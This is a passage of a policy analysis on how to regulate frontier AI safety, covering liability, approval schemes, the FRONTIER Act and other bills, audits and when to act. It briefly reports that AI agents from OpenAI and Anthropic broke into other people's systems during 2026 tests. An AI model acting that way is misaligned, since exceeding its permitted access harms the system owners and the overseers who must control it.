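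The most useful missing records are budget requests that managers refused, with the managers' reasons. The next most useful are warnings about risk, with the dates managers read them, and release schedules from before and after a rival's launch. Figures for the computing power budgeted for safety would also help, but a low figure wouldn't show whether managers had refused anything worth funding.

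A good first step for an auditor would be to compare how the four companies responded to METR's private reports, since all four took part in the same exercise. If they made the cheap improvements and refused only those that would slow down training, competition for speed would be a plausible cause. If they refused expensive improvements whether or not they caused delay, the auditor should find out how much of the expected harm would have fallen on outsiders. If a report never reached anyone who controlled a budget, the company might only need a better way of passing on warnings.

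## Choosing a rule that fits the failure

Suppose an auditor finds out why a developer refused the $60 million monitoring system. If managers refused because outsiders would bear most of the damage, making the developer pay for more of that damage would be enough to change their decision. If they refused because a rival would have overtaken them, they might refuse again even if the developer had to pay for all the damage.

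### The same safeguard under different rules

All the figures in this example are invented. Monitoring prevents $120 million of expected damage a year, of which the developer would bear $18 million. The table shows different combinations of rules and reasons for this gap.

| Why monitoring is missing | Rule | Developer's yearly gain from monitoring | Developer's cost | Does it monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
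| Harm to outsiders | None | $18 million | $60 million | No |
| Harm to outsiders | Developer bears half of the damage | $60 million | $60 million | Yes, just |
| Harm to outsiders | $42 million subsidy | $60 million | $60 million | Yes, just |
| Customers can't check | Auditors confirm which agents have monitoring, and customers pay $45 million more for them | $63 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Monitoring costs a $200 million lead if rivals don't wait | Developer bears all of the damage | $120 million | $260 million | No |
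| Monitoring costs a $200 million lead if rivals don't wait | Developer must monitor, and every rival must wait | $18 million | $60 million | Yes, because the law requires it |
| Rivals could copy the research that would make monitoring cheap | Public money pays for the research, which cuts the cost to $15 million | $18 million | $15 million | Yes |

Liability works well for harm to outsiders because nobody has to decide in advance which developers should monitor. At each of the four other developers in the example, monitoring would cost $60 million and prevent only $20 million of damage. Even if they had to pay for all the damage, they would choose not to monitor, which is also the better outcome for society. A subsidy leaves the choice to the developer too, but taxpayers bear the cost and the developer has a reason to overstate it.

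However, a developer with less than $10 billion to lose would bear less than half of a $20 billion loss, whatever a court ordered, and compulsory insurance would cover little of the rest. The government could instead charge the developer each year for the expected damage to outsiders, which is $170 million without monitoring and $68 million with it. Installing monitoring would cut the annual charge by $102 million. But the government would need a good estimate of the risk and an auditor to confirm that the monitoring was running.

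In the race, courts would have to award more than twice the actual damage to change the developer's decision, and a subsidy would have to reach $242 million. Most of that subsidy would replace profits the developer had lost to a rival. Under a common rule, the four developers whose agents rarely use payments networks could wait for the same period without installing anything. But if waiting cost customers more than $60 million a year, the rule would do more harm than good.

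In the research example, the developer would gain only $3 million a year from cheaper monitoring, so it would not pay for a $100 million project, even though society would gain much more. If monitoring cost $15 million, it would also be worth requiring at the other four developers. Where developers could afford the research together, Congress could simply clarify that sharing safety methods does not break competition law.

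### When the developer is too optimistic

Liability can fail even if a developer could pay for all the damage and has no rivals. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) analyzes a developer that expects its product to do less harm than the rest of society expects. If the developer thinks monitoring would cut the yearly chance of an accident by only 0.2 percentage points, it expects to save $40 million under full liability, which is less than monitoring costs, so it declines to monitor. A court could correct this by making the developer pay 1.5 times the damage. But if the developer believed the reduction was 0.1 points, it would have to pay three times the damage, and courts can't easily tell what a company believes.

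The paper's model has two periods. In the first, the developer can sell to everyone or test the product on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is. In the second period, the developer either sells to everyone or withdraws the product. Each sale benefits the user but does some harm to the whole population. The developer bears only a small part of that harm, so without a rule it releases some products that make society worse off.

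Guerreiro and colleagues compare two kinds of tax. The first, a tax on the damage that actually occurs, gives the best result if the developer and society agree about the risk. If the developer is more optimistic than society, it expects a small tax bill and releases too much. The tax also fails if the developer can't pay more than its sales revenue.

A tax on expected damage, which the regulator sets in advance, works better. But an optimistic developer may still test on too many people, because it thinks the test will probably lead to a profitable release. The regulator could correct for this if it knew how optimistic the developer was. But if it asked, the developer would have a reason to understate its optimism, since less optimistic developers would pay less tax.

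The authors therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first either lets the developer release the product to everyone or requires a test and limits the number of people in it. After seeing the test results, the regulator approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the developer's ability to pay doesn't matter. In the model, two-stage approval gives the best possible outcome.

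Approval does better than taxes only in controlling the size of the test. In the second period, the best tax is either zero or all of the sales revenue, which has the same effect as approval or a ban. According to the paper, a more complicated tax that jumps sharply when the developer departs from the right decision could do as well as approval.

Regulators already use similar methods. Britain's financial regulator began letting firms test new products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed.

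Frontier AI fits the model less well than a new kind of bank account does. In the model, harm grows with the number of users, so a small test is fairly safe. But in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other people's systems during tests that involved no customers. The first approval would therefore have to cover the test environment and the company's internal use of its AI. The developer in the model can also withdraw its product, but a real developer cannot do this once it has published the weights. The model's regulator always acts in society's interest, although Guerreiro and colleagues warn that dominant firms may shape the rules for their own benefit.

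### Private regulators and protection from lawsuits

Two-stage approval requires a regulator that can judge test results, and governments struggle to hire people who can. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that private companies do most of the regulating. The government would choose the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions. It would then license private regulators that showed they could achieve that outcome, and check their results. Companies would have to buy regulation from one of these regulators. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated this way.

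Legislators can't easily turn a goal such as fairness into technical requirements for a machine-learning system, but if industry writes the requirements, voters lose control over choices about values. Hadfield and Clark would therefore leave those choices to elected governments and let private regulators compete to find the best methods. A private regulator of banks, for instance, might build software that continuously samples their transactions. Private regulators could also work in several countries, with a license from each.

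Private regulation should work best for harms that happen often. If one private regulator's clients approve twice as many fraudulent payments as another's, the government can see the difference within months. For accidents that happen once in a century, it would have to rely on indirect measures, such as how often agents exceed their permissions, which a private regulator might learn to improve without reducing the danger. Developers would also prefer a lenient regulator, much as the plants in Gujarat gained from lenient auditors. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach won't suit every circumstance.

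*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes voluntary certification for developers. A government-authorized private body would certify developers that met its standards, and certified developers could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing their models. *Putting Private Governance Into Action*, published in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes a broader version that would protect developers from all tort claims in a state. The private body would audit each developer once a year and could withdraw the protection. Reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers would not receive it.

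Protecting a developer from lawsuits can make it more careful if it must take precautions to get the protection. Suppose the payments accident would happen only if a customer misused an agent, and lawsuits would make the developer pay for 25% of the damage on top of the 15% it already bears. Monitoring would then save the developer 40% of $120 million, or $48 million, which is less than monitoring costs. If a certificate required monitoring and ended the lawsuits, the developer would save $18 million of its own losses and avoid all $50 million of expected claims. The total of $68 million is more than monitoring costs, so the developer would install it.

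Under this arrangement, victims give up about $20 million a year in expected compensation even with monitoring, and the developer has less reason to do anything the certificate doesn't require. If victims rarely won in court, protection would be worth too little to attract developers. The narrower version would not have applied to the 2026 break-ins, because no customer misused the agents.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given certified developers a defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage unless they caused the harm through intentional misconduct. Certifiers would have served renewable three-year terms. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance instead, because insurers would lose their own money if they judged a risk badly. This is a good reason to trust insurers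 more than certifiers on losses they can cover, but insurers could not come close to paying for the largest losses.

### What the main measures require

Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law by early December 2026. It had one detailed bipartisan bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on July 23 (LegiScan, 2026), and Anthropic was circulating a rival draft. California and New York had passed transparency laws, the EU had a voluntary code of practice linked to its AI Act, and six companies had signed the White House Accord.

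| Measure | Who it covers | What outside examiners judge | Who sets the standard | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Whether controls work as intended | The companies | A board committee ensures that staff fix the problem |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Whether the company follows its own safety framework | The company, subject to federal minimums | Publication, and fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking the framework |
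| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Whether precautions are adequate | Licensed examiners, whose plans need federal approval | A written response within 14 days, and possible suspension if the risk is imminent |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers | The company and its models | Developers write their own frameworks | A judge may suspend the model if the risk is imminent |
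| California's SB 53 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | No duty to hire an auditor | The company | Fines of up to $1 million for violating the law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | No duty to hire an auditor | The company | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | The model's risks, with exceptions | Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission endorsed it | Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue |

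The Accord leaves the most discretion to the companies. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company is to monitor its models, appoint an internal team to check the monitoring, engage an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent directors oversee the results. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor. The Accord might help a company catch something it had overlooked, since more people would be looking, but it gives the company no new financial reason to protect outsiders.

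The state laws mainly address hidden information. California's SB 53 requires companies to publish safety policies, give the authorities confidential internal assessments and protect whistleblowers, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. New York's law is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 also requires independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

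The EU code gives outsiders a broader role. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. Because auditors are scarce, the second exception could matter a good deal.

### Where the FRONTIER Act falls short of the diagnosis

The FRONTIER Act would produce better evidence about causes than any of the other measures. Auditors would have access to the records and staff they reasonably needed, and when a large developer departed from its own safety framework, the auditors would have to report the company's reason. That requirement could reveal that a manager had shortened a test to catch up with a rival, but not why a company had left a safeguard out of its framework.

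For the very largest developers, the examiner must also judge whether the precautions are adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation calls this the main difference between the two levels of audit. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a weaker test than asking whether a further safeguard would be worth its cost. Suppose a developer's agents bring $1 billion of benefits a year and, without monitoring, $200 million of expected damage. The developer's precautions would pass, even though $60 million of monitoring would prevent $120 million of the damage. Congress could fix this by asking examiners to report any missing safeguard that would prevent more harm than it cost.

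The bill's section on these examinations also sets no fine for leaving a weakness uncorrected, although it allows fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to report. After a critical report, a developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the examiner has seven more days to say whether that is enough. The Commerce Department might be able to add a fine for uncorrected weaknesses by regulation. Without one, a developer that saved $42 million a year by going without monitoring might decide to accept the bad publicity.

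If an examiner finds an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The risk must involve an accident that threatens more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The bill defines an imminent risk as one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this definition could include a 1% yearly chance of disabling a payments network, because the risk exists today even if the accident is unlikely. A court might well read it more narrowly.

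Anthropic's draft uses the same thresholds but requires a court order to suspend a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge for that order. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies from political pressure, which Anthropic has reason to worry about, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. But getting approval could take too long in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and the developer challenge the order afterwards. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. One difference is that evaluators would have to register with the government under Anthropic's draft but wouldn't need a license.

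Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that Anthropic's draft bill would not let the government block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the draft ignores harms such as AI-powered fraud. The threshold is easier to defend if it applies only to the power to block models. A large developer can pay for a $500 million accident, so lawsuits can give it a reason to prevent one. The objection is stronger for deaths, and in places where victims can't sue successfully. The draft also includes duties that don't depend on the threshold. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, they include publishing reports on new models and telling the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.

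The 2026 break-ins caused far less than $1 billion of damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to report any "loss of control" of a frontier model within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. If the Medicare breach qualified, OpenAI would have had to report it by mid-August, almost four weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the report would have gone to the US Commerce Department. A duty to tell the victim would do more to make lawsuits possible.

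Other bills address those break-ins more directly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Both bills fit the externality well, at least for losses a developer can pay. Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Jay Obernolte, also sponsors the CLAIM Act. The FRONTIER and CLAIM Acts would work better together than alone.

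None of the measures in the table limits how fast developers advance, and Gan's model suggests that audits alone would leave the race unchanged. A common waiting period or a pause that bound every developer would fit that failure better. Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until the government had set up a safety agency. The pause would remove the pressure to race within the United States, but it would also stop a developer that had already taken every worthwhile precaution.

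The measures do even less for safety research that rivals could copy. None of the measures in the table pays for research, although the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set best practices, which might help them share methods.

### Regulating models, uses or companies

A rule can apply to models above some size, to particular uses, or to companies. The computing power used in training is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A threshold based on it could miss a dangerous model built with better methods and include a harmless one.

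Rules about specific uses suit dangers that depend on where a model is deployed. In the monitoring example, the danger comes from access to payment networks, so a rule covering only agents with that access would avoid wasting money on agents without it. But it would miss weaknesses that arise before a model has any customers, such as poor protection of the weights or a badly designed test environment.

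Rules for companies can cover those weaknesses, along with budgets, deadlines and internal agents, so they are the natural choice when the failure lies in a company's incentives. They are also harder to escape by splitting one large training run into several smaller ones. The main risk is that regulators will impose the same safeguard on every company, including those that have little need for it. In the example, that mistake costs $160 million a year. It would be better to use company size to decide whom to audit, and the audit findings to decide which safeguards to require.

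The FRONTIER Act's duties apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A company's size, measured by its revenue and AI spending, determines how many duties it has. Representative Scott Franklin argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that counting AI spending spares startups from needless red tape.

Because the definition of a large company also counts revenue, a company that had spent $20 billion on AI but had not started selling anything would not count as large. It would have to report safety incidents but would not need a safety framework or an auditor, even if it was using a very dangerous model internally. Congress could close this gap by making high spending sufficient on its own.

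### Capture, incumbents and scarce auditors

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this charge against the Accord. It argues that the signatories already do everything the Accord asks, so if Congress made it law, only their smaller competitors would face new costs. The Accord does say that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also described the companies' safety campaign as an attempt to keep out rivals.

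Audit fees are unlikely to keep companies of the size covered by the FRONTIER Act out of the market. A moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more. That $1 million is 0.1% of spending for a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, but 5% for a startup that has spent $20 million. Duties that delay a release or require new departments could cost far more than the audit, so a regulator should estimate those costs separately for smaller firms.

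Incumbents can also gain from a rule that is too weak, especially if it overrides stronger ones. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. It is meant to override state laws including those in California, New York and Illinois, though states could still regulate how people use AI. Anthropic's draft would override many of the same state rules. A single national rule saves companies from meeting several sets of requirements, but if that rule were weak, states could not make up for it with stronger ones. Congress could reduce that risk by overriding state audit laws only once federal audits were running.

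The FRONTIER Act has several protections against capture. Examiners for the largest developers must disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. They can lose their licenses if models they approved prove inadequate, unless they had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on how independent the examiners were. But developers would still hire their own examiners, so assigning examiners at random would be a valuable addition.

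The bill also protects licensed examiners from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct. Few firms might want the work without some protection, since one accident could bankrupt them. But under the bill, a careless examiner would risk only its license and reputation. Capping an examiner's liability at a few times its fee instead would preserve some of its incentive to be careful, and insurers could cover that amount.

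A shortage of examiners could weaken the system in its first years. The bill lets examiners hire specialist subcontractors. It also gives the largest developers a year to comply, starting when the government licenses the first examiner able to take a client. One small firm that can take only one client could therefore start that year for all of them. The government should wait to enforce the rule until licensed examiners can serve every developer it covers, or have public staff do the remaining work. If the government licenses weak firms just to meet the deadline, developers will have lenient examiners to choose from.

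### Reviewing a rule and ending it

A rule can outlive the failure that justified it. In the monitoring example, three kinds of change would each be a reason to drop the requirement:

- A new liability law makes the developer bear 55% of the damage. Monitoring now saves it $66 million, so it would buy the system anyway.
- The cost of monitoring falls to $15 million, which is less than the $18 million the developer already saves.
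- Better-designed agents make accidents rarer, so monitoring prevents only $40 million of damage a year. It is no longer worth $60 million to anyone.

A market failure may persist even when every developer has the safeguard, since the rule may be the only reason they have it. Auditors should recheck the evidence that first identified the cause, such as how much of the damage the developer would bear. If developers regularly do more than the rule requires, the rule may no longer be affecting their decisions.

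It is harder for a regulator to declare a race over, because a rival can catch up within months. The regulator could suspend a waiting period while one developer has a secure lead, provided the rule returns automatically when the gap closes. For dangers that could kill many people, it would be safer to keep the audits and incident reports after dropping the more expensive duties, so that someone would notice if the failure returned.

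The FRONTIER Act has some of this flexibility. The Commerce Department would review its minimum requirements for safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds at least every two years. It could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so it could exempt companies but not add a smaller one whose model had become dangerous. Emergency orders would lapse after 45 or 90 days, depending on the type, and renewing a final order would require a new finding of risk. The sponsors' summary gives no expiry date for the ordinary duties. Congress could require a vote on them every five years, after auditors reported on whether each cause remained. However, these votes would also give the industry a regular chance to lobby for repeal.

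Any of these details could change before a law passes. The Crowell & Moring article reported 11 co-sponsors for the FRONTIER Act in November, but if the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, but President Trump could still veto its bills. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had not agreed on the core of a bill or on whether it should override state laws.

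## Acting before the audit evidence is complete

No audit has yet explained why a frontier developer left out a safeguard, so a government can either regulate on the evidence it has or wait for better evidence. Waiting makes sense only if that evidence is coming and not too much goes wrong in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

Dean Ball, the main drafter of the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, argued for waiting in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that runs a podcast on AI risk. He put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, but he doesn't want laws to rest on guesses about what it will be like. He thinks early rules are hard to undo and shape everything that follows, so a law based on a wrong guess could bring about the future it was meant to prevent. Nobody yet knows, for example, whether AI companies will end up like utilities or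 like Standard Oil. Openly available models might stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, or they might turn out to be terrible.

Ball also gives a technical example. Today's models are poor at learning new skills on the job. Developers might solve this by letting a model process far more text at once, which would change little for a regulator. Or they might build models that update their own weights as they work. A rule that required one test of a finished model would then make little sense, because the model would keep changing after the test.

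He also argues that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because the public should notice a problem first and officials should then respond. He makes exceptions for dangers that experts understand well. For example, he thinks governments were right to act early on quantum computers, because mathematicians know why these could break today's encryption and replacements for that encryption exist. He would also strengthen defenses against biological and cyber attacks now. But he worries that interest groups such as teachers' unions would turn a powerful AI safety regulator into a tool for protecting jobs.

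*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives some historical support for caution about regulating early. The personal computer made a 1992 US law on home taping mostly obsolete almost at once, while the government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million.

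Ball opposed SB 1047 but supported its milder successor, SB 53, a year later. By then, OpenAI's first reasoning model had convinced him that the dangers were closer. He points out that no catastrophe occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is weak evidence that waiting was safe, because a year without a catastrophe was likely under either law.

His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a government waiting for a clear view may never get one, because AI keeps changing. Rules and inspectors also take time to put in place, and starting early would leave time to correct mistakes.

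### How Ball's view changed in 2026

In February 2026, Ball still opposed safety standards because he doubted that officials could write good ones. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* says that trusting the developers is the best option available, but that this trust should not be blind. Ball wanted independent experts to verify that developers keep their published safety commitments, as accountants verify company accounts. By his estimate, financial audits cost the average public company less than 0.1% of its revenue. He thought the time for such checks would come within a year or two.

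In June the government cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. He called for thorough audits of the companies themselves and said the government could require the largest ones to hold a certificate, though he was also open to rewarding certified companies instead. He conceded that critics could legitimately object to checking companies against their own safety frameworks, but argued that developers are best placed to write the first standards and that there isn't much time.

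Ball then joined OpenAI and signed the July statement asking the government to support ways of slowing AI. In Berruezo's interview *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026), Ball suggested slowing the growth of AI's intelligence for 6 to 12 months while researchers make models easier to monitor. He also warned that badly designed authority to slow AI could become a tyrannical power grab. Days later, according to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that experts could no longer, or soon would no longer be able to, guarantee that frontier systems won't do dangerous things.

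So Ball changed his mind about when to require audits and prepare for a slowdown, but much less about detailed safety standards. This fits his view of government, since by mid-2026 there were real problems to react to. His new employer would be subject to the audits and might well prefer them to what happened in June, but he had argued for outside verification long before he took the job.

The events of June are also evidence against simply waiting, because a government that hasn't prepared may end up with a hasty rule instead of no rule.

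### What a year's wait is worth

Consider a hypothetical rule that would cost $2 billion, none of it recoverable, and would save $5 billion if a market failure is real. If there is a 50% chance that the failure is real, acting now would save $2.5 billion on average, for a net gain of $0.5 billion after subtracting the cost.

Now suppose a free audit would settle the question in a year. The government would adopt the rule only if the failure was real, for a net gain of $3 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $1.5 billion on average, before subtracting the harm that occurs during the year. If the failure is real and the delay costs $1 billion, the average loss is $0.5 billion and waiting is still the better choice. If the delay costs $2 billion, the two choices are equal. In general, waiting for a conclusive audit is better when

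(1 − *p*) × *W* > *p* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the failure is real, *W* is what the government would waste on a mistaken rule, and *D* is the harm the delay would cause if the failure is real.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value of acting now | Value of waiting, before the cost of delay | Waiting is better if the delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $2 billion |
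| The failure is 80% likely | $2 billion | $2.4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| The audit is right 70% of the time | $0.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.7 billion |
| The audit misses half of real failures but raises no false alarms | $0.5 billion | $0.75 billion | $1 billion |
| The audit is right 60% of the time | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | Never better |
| A mistaken rule wastes another $1 billion because it is hard to repeal | $0 | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
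| The government can recover $1 billion if the rule was a mistake | $1 billion | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

An audit that is right 60% of the time is useless here, because no result would give the government a reason to change its mind. Even if the audit finds no failure, there is still a 40% chance of one, and at 40% the rule breaks even.

The last two rows quantify Ball's worry about rules that are hard to undo. He told 80,000 Hours that being 60% or 70% confident in a vision of the future is not enough to recommend policies that affect many people. In this example, a rule with a 65% chance of being needed would gain $1.25 billion on average. With no better evidence coming, rejecting it would make sense only if a mistaken rule wasted more than about $5.6 billion. That could happen if the rule froze the industry in a bad form for decades, but is much less likely if the rule expires after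 two years.

### Evidence that may never arrive

The calculation assumes that somebody will do the audit. If nobody does, the government will know no more after a year's delay than it did before. Developers can still refuse an audit or limit what the auditor sees. If the government won't act without proof of the cause, a developer that fears an expensive rule has a reason to keep poor records. Even a developer that cooperates may not have recorded why it rejected a safeguard.

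Some losses during the wait may also be permanent. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a developer can withdraw a model from sale or stop using it internally, but that the weights remain a target for thieves once the model exists. If somebody steals them, a later rule can't undo the theft.

A small chance of such a loss can reverse the decision. Suppose the delay costs $0.5 billion in ordinary accidents, so that waiting for a conclusive audit is better than acting now by $0.75 billion. Now suppose that, if the failure is real, a year without the rule also adds one percentage point to the chance of a theft that causes $300 billion of damage. That raises the expected cost of delay in that case by $3 billion, and acting now becomes better by $0.75 billion. The two choices would be equal if the delay added half a percentage point, and nobody can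 estimate the chance of such a theft that precisely.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His warning concerns a technical problem, so it supports a higher estimate of the danger but doesn't show that a market failure is the cause.

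### The case for audits before release

One response is to make developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Vetting of AI models is voluntary, and Sexton considers the $15 million budget of CAISI, the government's testing center, too small for systematic work. The White House therefore decides case by case.

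A typical version of the proposal has a public standard, an independent audit against it, and a regulator that can block a model that fails. Developers would have a reason to produce evidence, because they couldn't release the model without it. The auditor should test the model with and without its safeguards, since either result alone can mislead. Supporters add that safety rules in aviation, medicine and nuclear power began before those fields had a mature science of safety.

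This approach helps when the cause of a safety gap is unknown, because a regulator can block a dangerous model whether the developer was ignoring harm to outsiders, racing a rival or making a mistake. But it may also block or delay models whose missing safeguards weren't worth their cost.

The delay could be expensive because, as Ball explains in *What Should Be Done*, developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If a model leads for six months, a six-week audit takes up almost a quarter of that time. The developer loses less if its rivals have to wait too, but customers still get the model later. The standard also has to exist before the law takes effect. Ball thinks officials who don't know what they are looking for will refuse every request.

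A more serious weakness is that an audit before release comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the break-ins of 2026. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) therefore calls for legal measures that make development itself safe. Ball expects more and more of the important decisions to come before release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. The audit would have to take place before dangerous tests begin, like the first stage of a two-stage approval.

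### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose "radical optionality", a course between regulating now and waiting. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for the moment but quickly build up the information, staff and legal powers they would need to regulate well. Winter and Bullock assume that AI might transform society within ten years, that nobody can predict how, that governments will have to oversee it if it does, and that preparing will take years.

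Winter and Bullock would start by requiring companies to publish their safety policies and report confidential details to the government. Independent audits would then check whether a company's policies are adequate and whether it follows them. Winter and Bullock would also protect whistleblowers, pay for more government experts, and let an agency update the definition of a frontier model so that it doesn't go out of date, as SB 1047's definition would have.

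The reporting duties could be very light. By their account, a rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. Their "radical" proposal is to spend almost any amount of public money on preparation, even with a 95% chance of wasting it. This goes too far, because each measure should still do more good than the best alternative use of the money, and a larger budget can't quickly end the shortage of auditors.

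They consider the objection that a regulator given new tools will look for problems to use them on. They answer that information and expertise are hard to abuse, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Events in June, two months after the essay appeared, support their answer. The government restricted two companies' models even though, according to Ball, nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. Officials' lack of expertise didn't stop them from intervening, and it probably made the intervention cruder.

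An administration that wanted to punish a developer could still search the developer's confidential reports for an excuse. Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposal because of this risk of abuse.

### Deciding in advance what would trigger a rule

Winter and Bullock also suggest rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues apply this idea to AI that automates AI research. The government would decide in advance what level of automation was dangerous. If AI passed that level, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would be worth it, so they favor preparations that have little downside if the danger never appears and don't put careful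 developers at a disadvantage.

Congress could do the same for market failures. The table gives an example, with illustrative thresholds.

| Finding that a public body confirms | Rule that takes effect |
|---|---|
| Managers at two developers refused a worthwhile safeguard because outsiders would bear the damage | Developers pay for more of the damage, or must install the safeguard if they couldn't pay |
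| Three developers cut their safety tests by a quarter after a rival's launch, and better tools don't explain it | All frontier developers observe a common waiting period |
| Two developers' public safety claims are much rosier than their records | Independent auditors must certify such claims |
| Developers rejected worthwhile safety research because rivals could copy it | Public money pays for the research |
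| A worthwhile safeguard is missing, and after 18 months the auditors can't tell why or the developer has withheld records | The developer must install the safeguard for two years |

The last row prevents a developer from avoiding regulation by hiding the cause. It also covers cases in which the developer is honest but the records don't settle the question. The auditors would still have to show that the safeguard was worth its cost.

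Writing the rules in advance shortens the delay. In the $2 billion example, suppose that each year without the rule costs $0.7 billion if the failure is real. Waiting one year for a conclusive audit is then clearly better than acting now. But if Congress needs another two years to pass a law after the audit, the three-year delay costs $2.1 billion and acting now is slightly better. If the rule is already law and needs only a confirmed finding to take effect, the delay is back to one year. The government would still be reactive in Ball's sense, because the rule would not bind anyone until someone found a problem.

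Triggers give managers one more reason to leave their motives out of the minutes, so developers should have to keep budget requests, risk warnings and release schedules from the start. Because a trigger can also be badly chosen, the public body should be able to suspend a rule that plainly doesn't fit, provided it publishes its reasons.

Congress may pass only half of this arrangement. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, writes that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He sees signs that whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting could win that much support, but expects a strong AI safety bill to have trouble doing so. If Congress passed the reporting duties without the triggers, the government would have better evidence but would still have to wait for another law.

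### Whether an audit mandate needs a shown failure

Compulsory audits are themselves a regulation, so the government should first show that a market failure justifies them. The relevant failure is that outsiders can't observe how safe a developer is.

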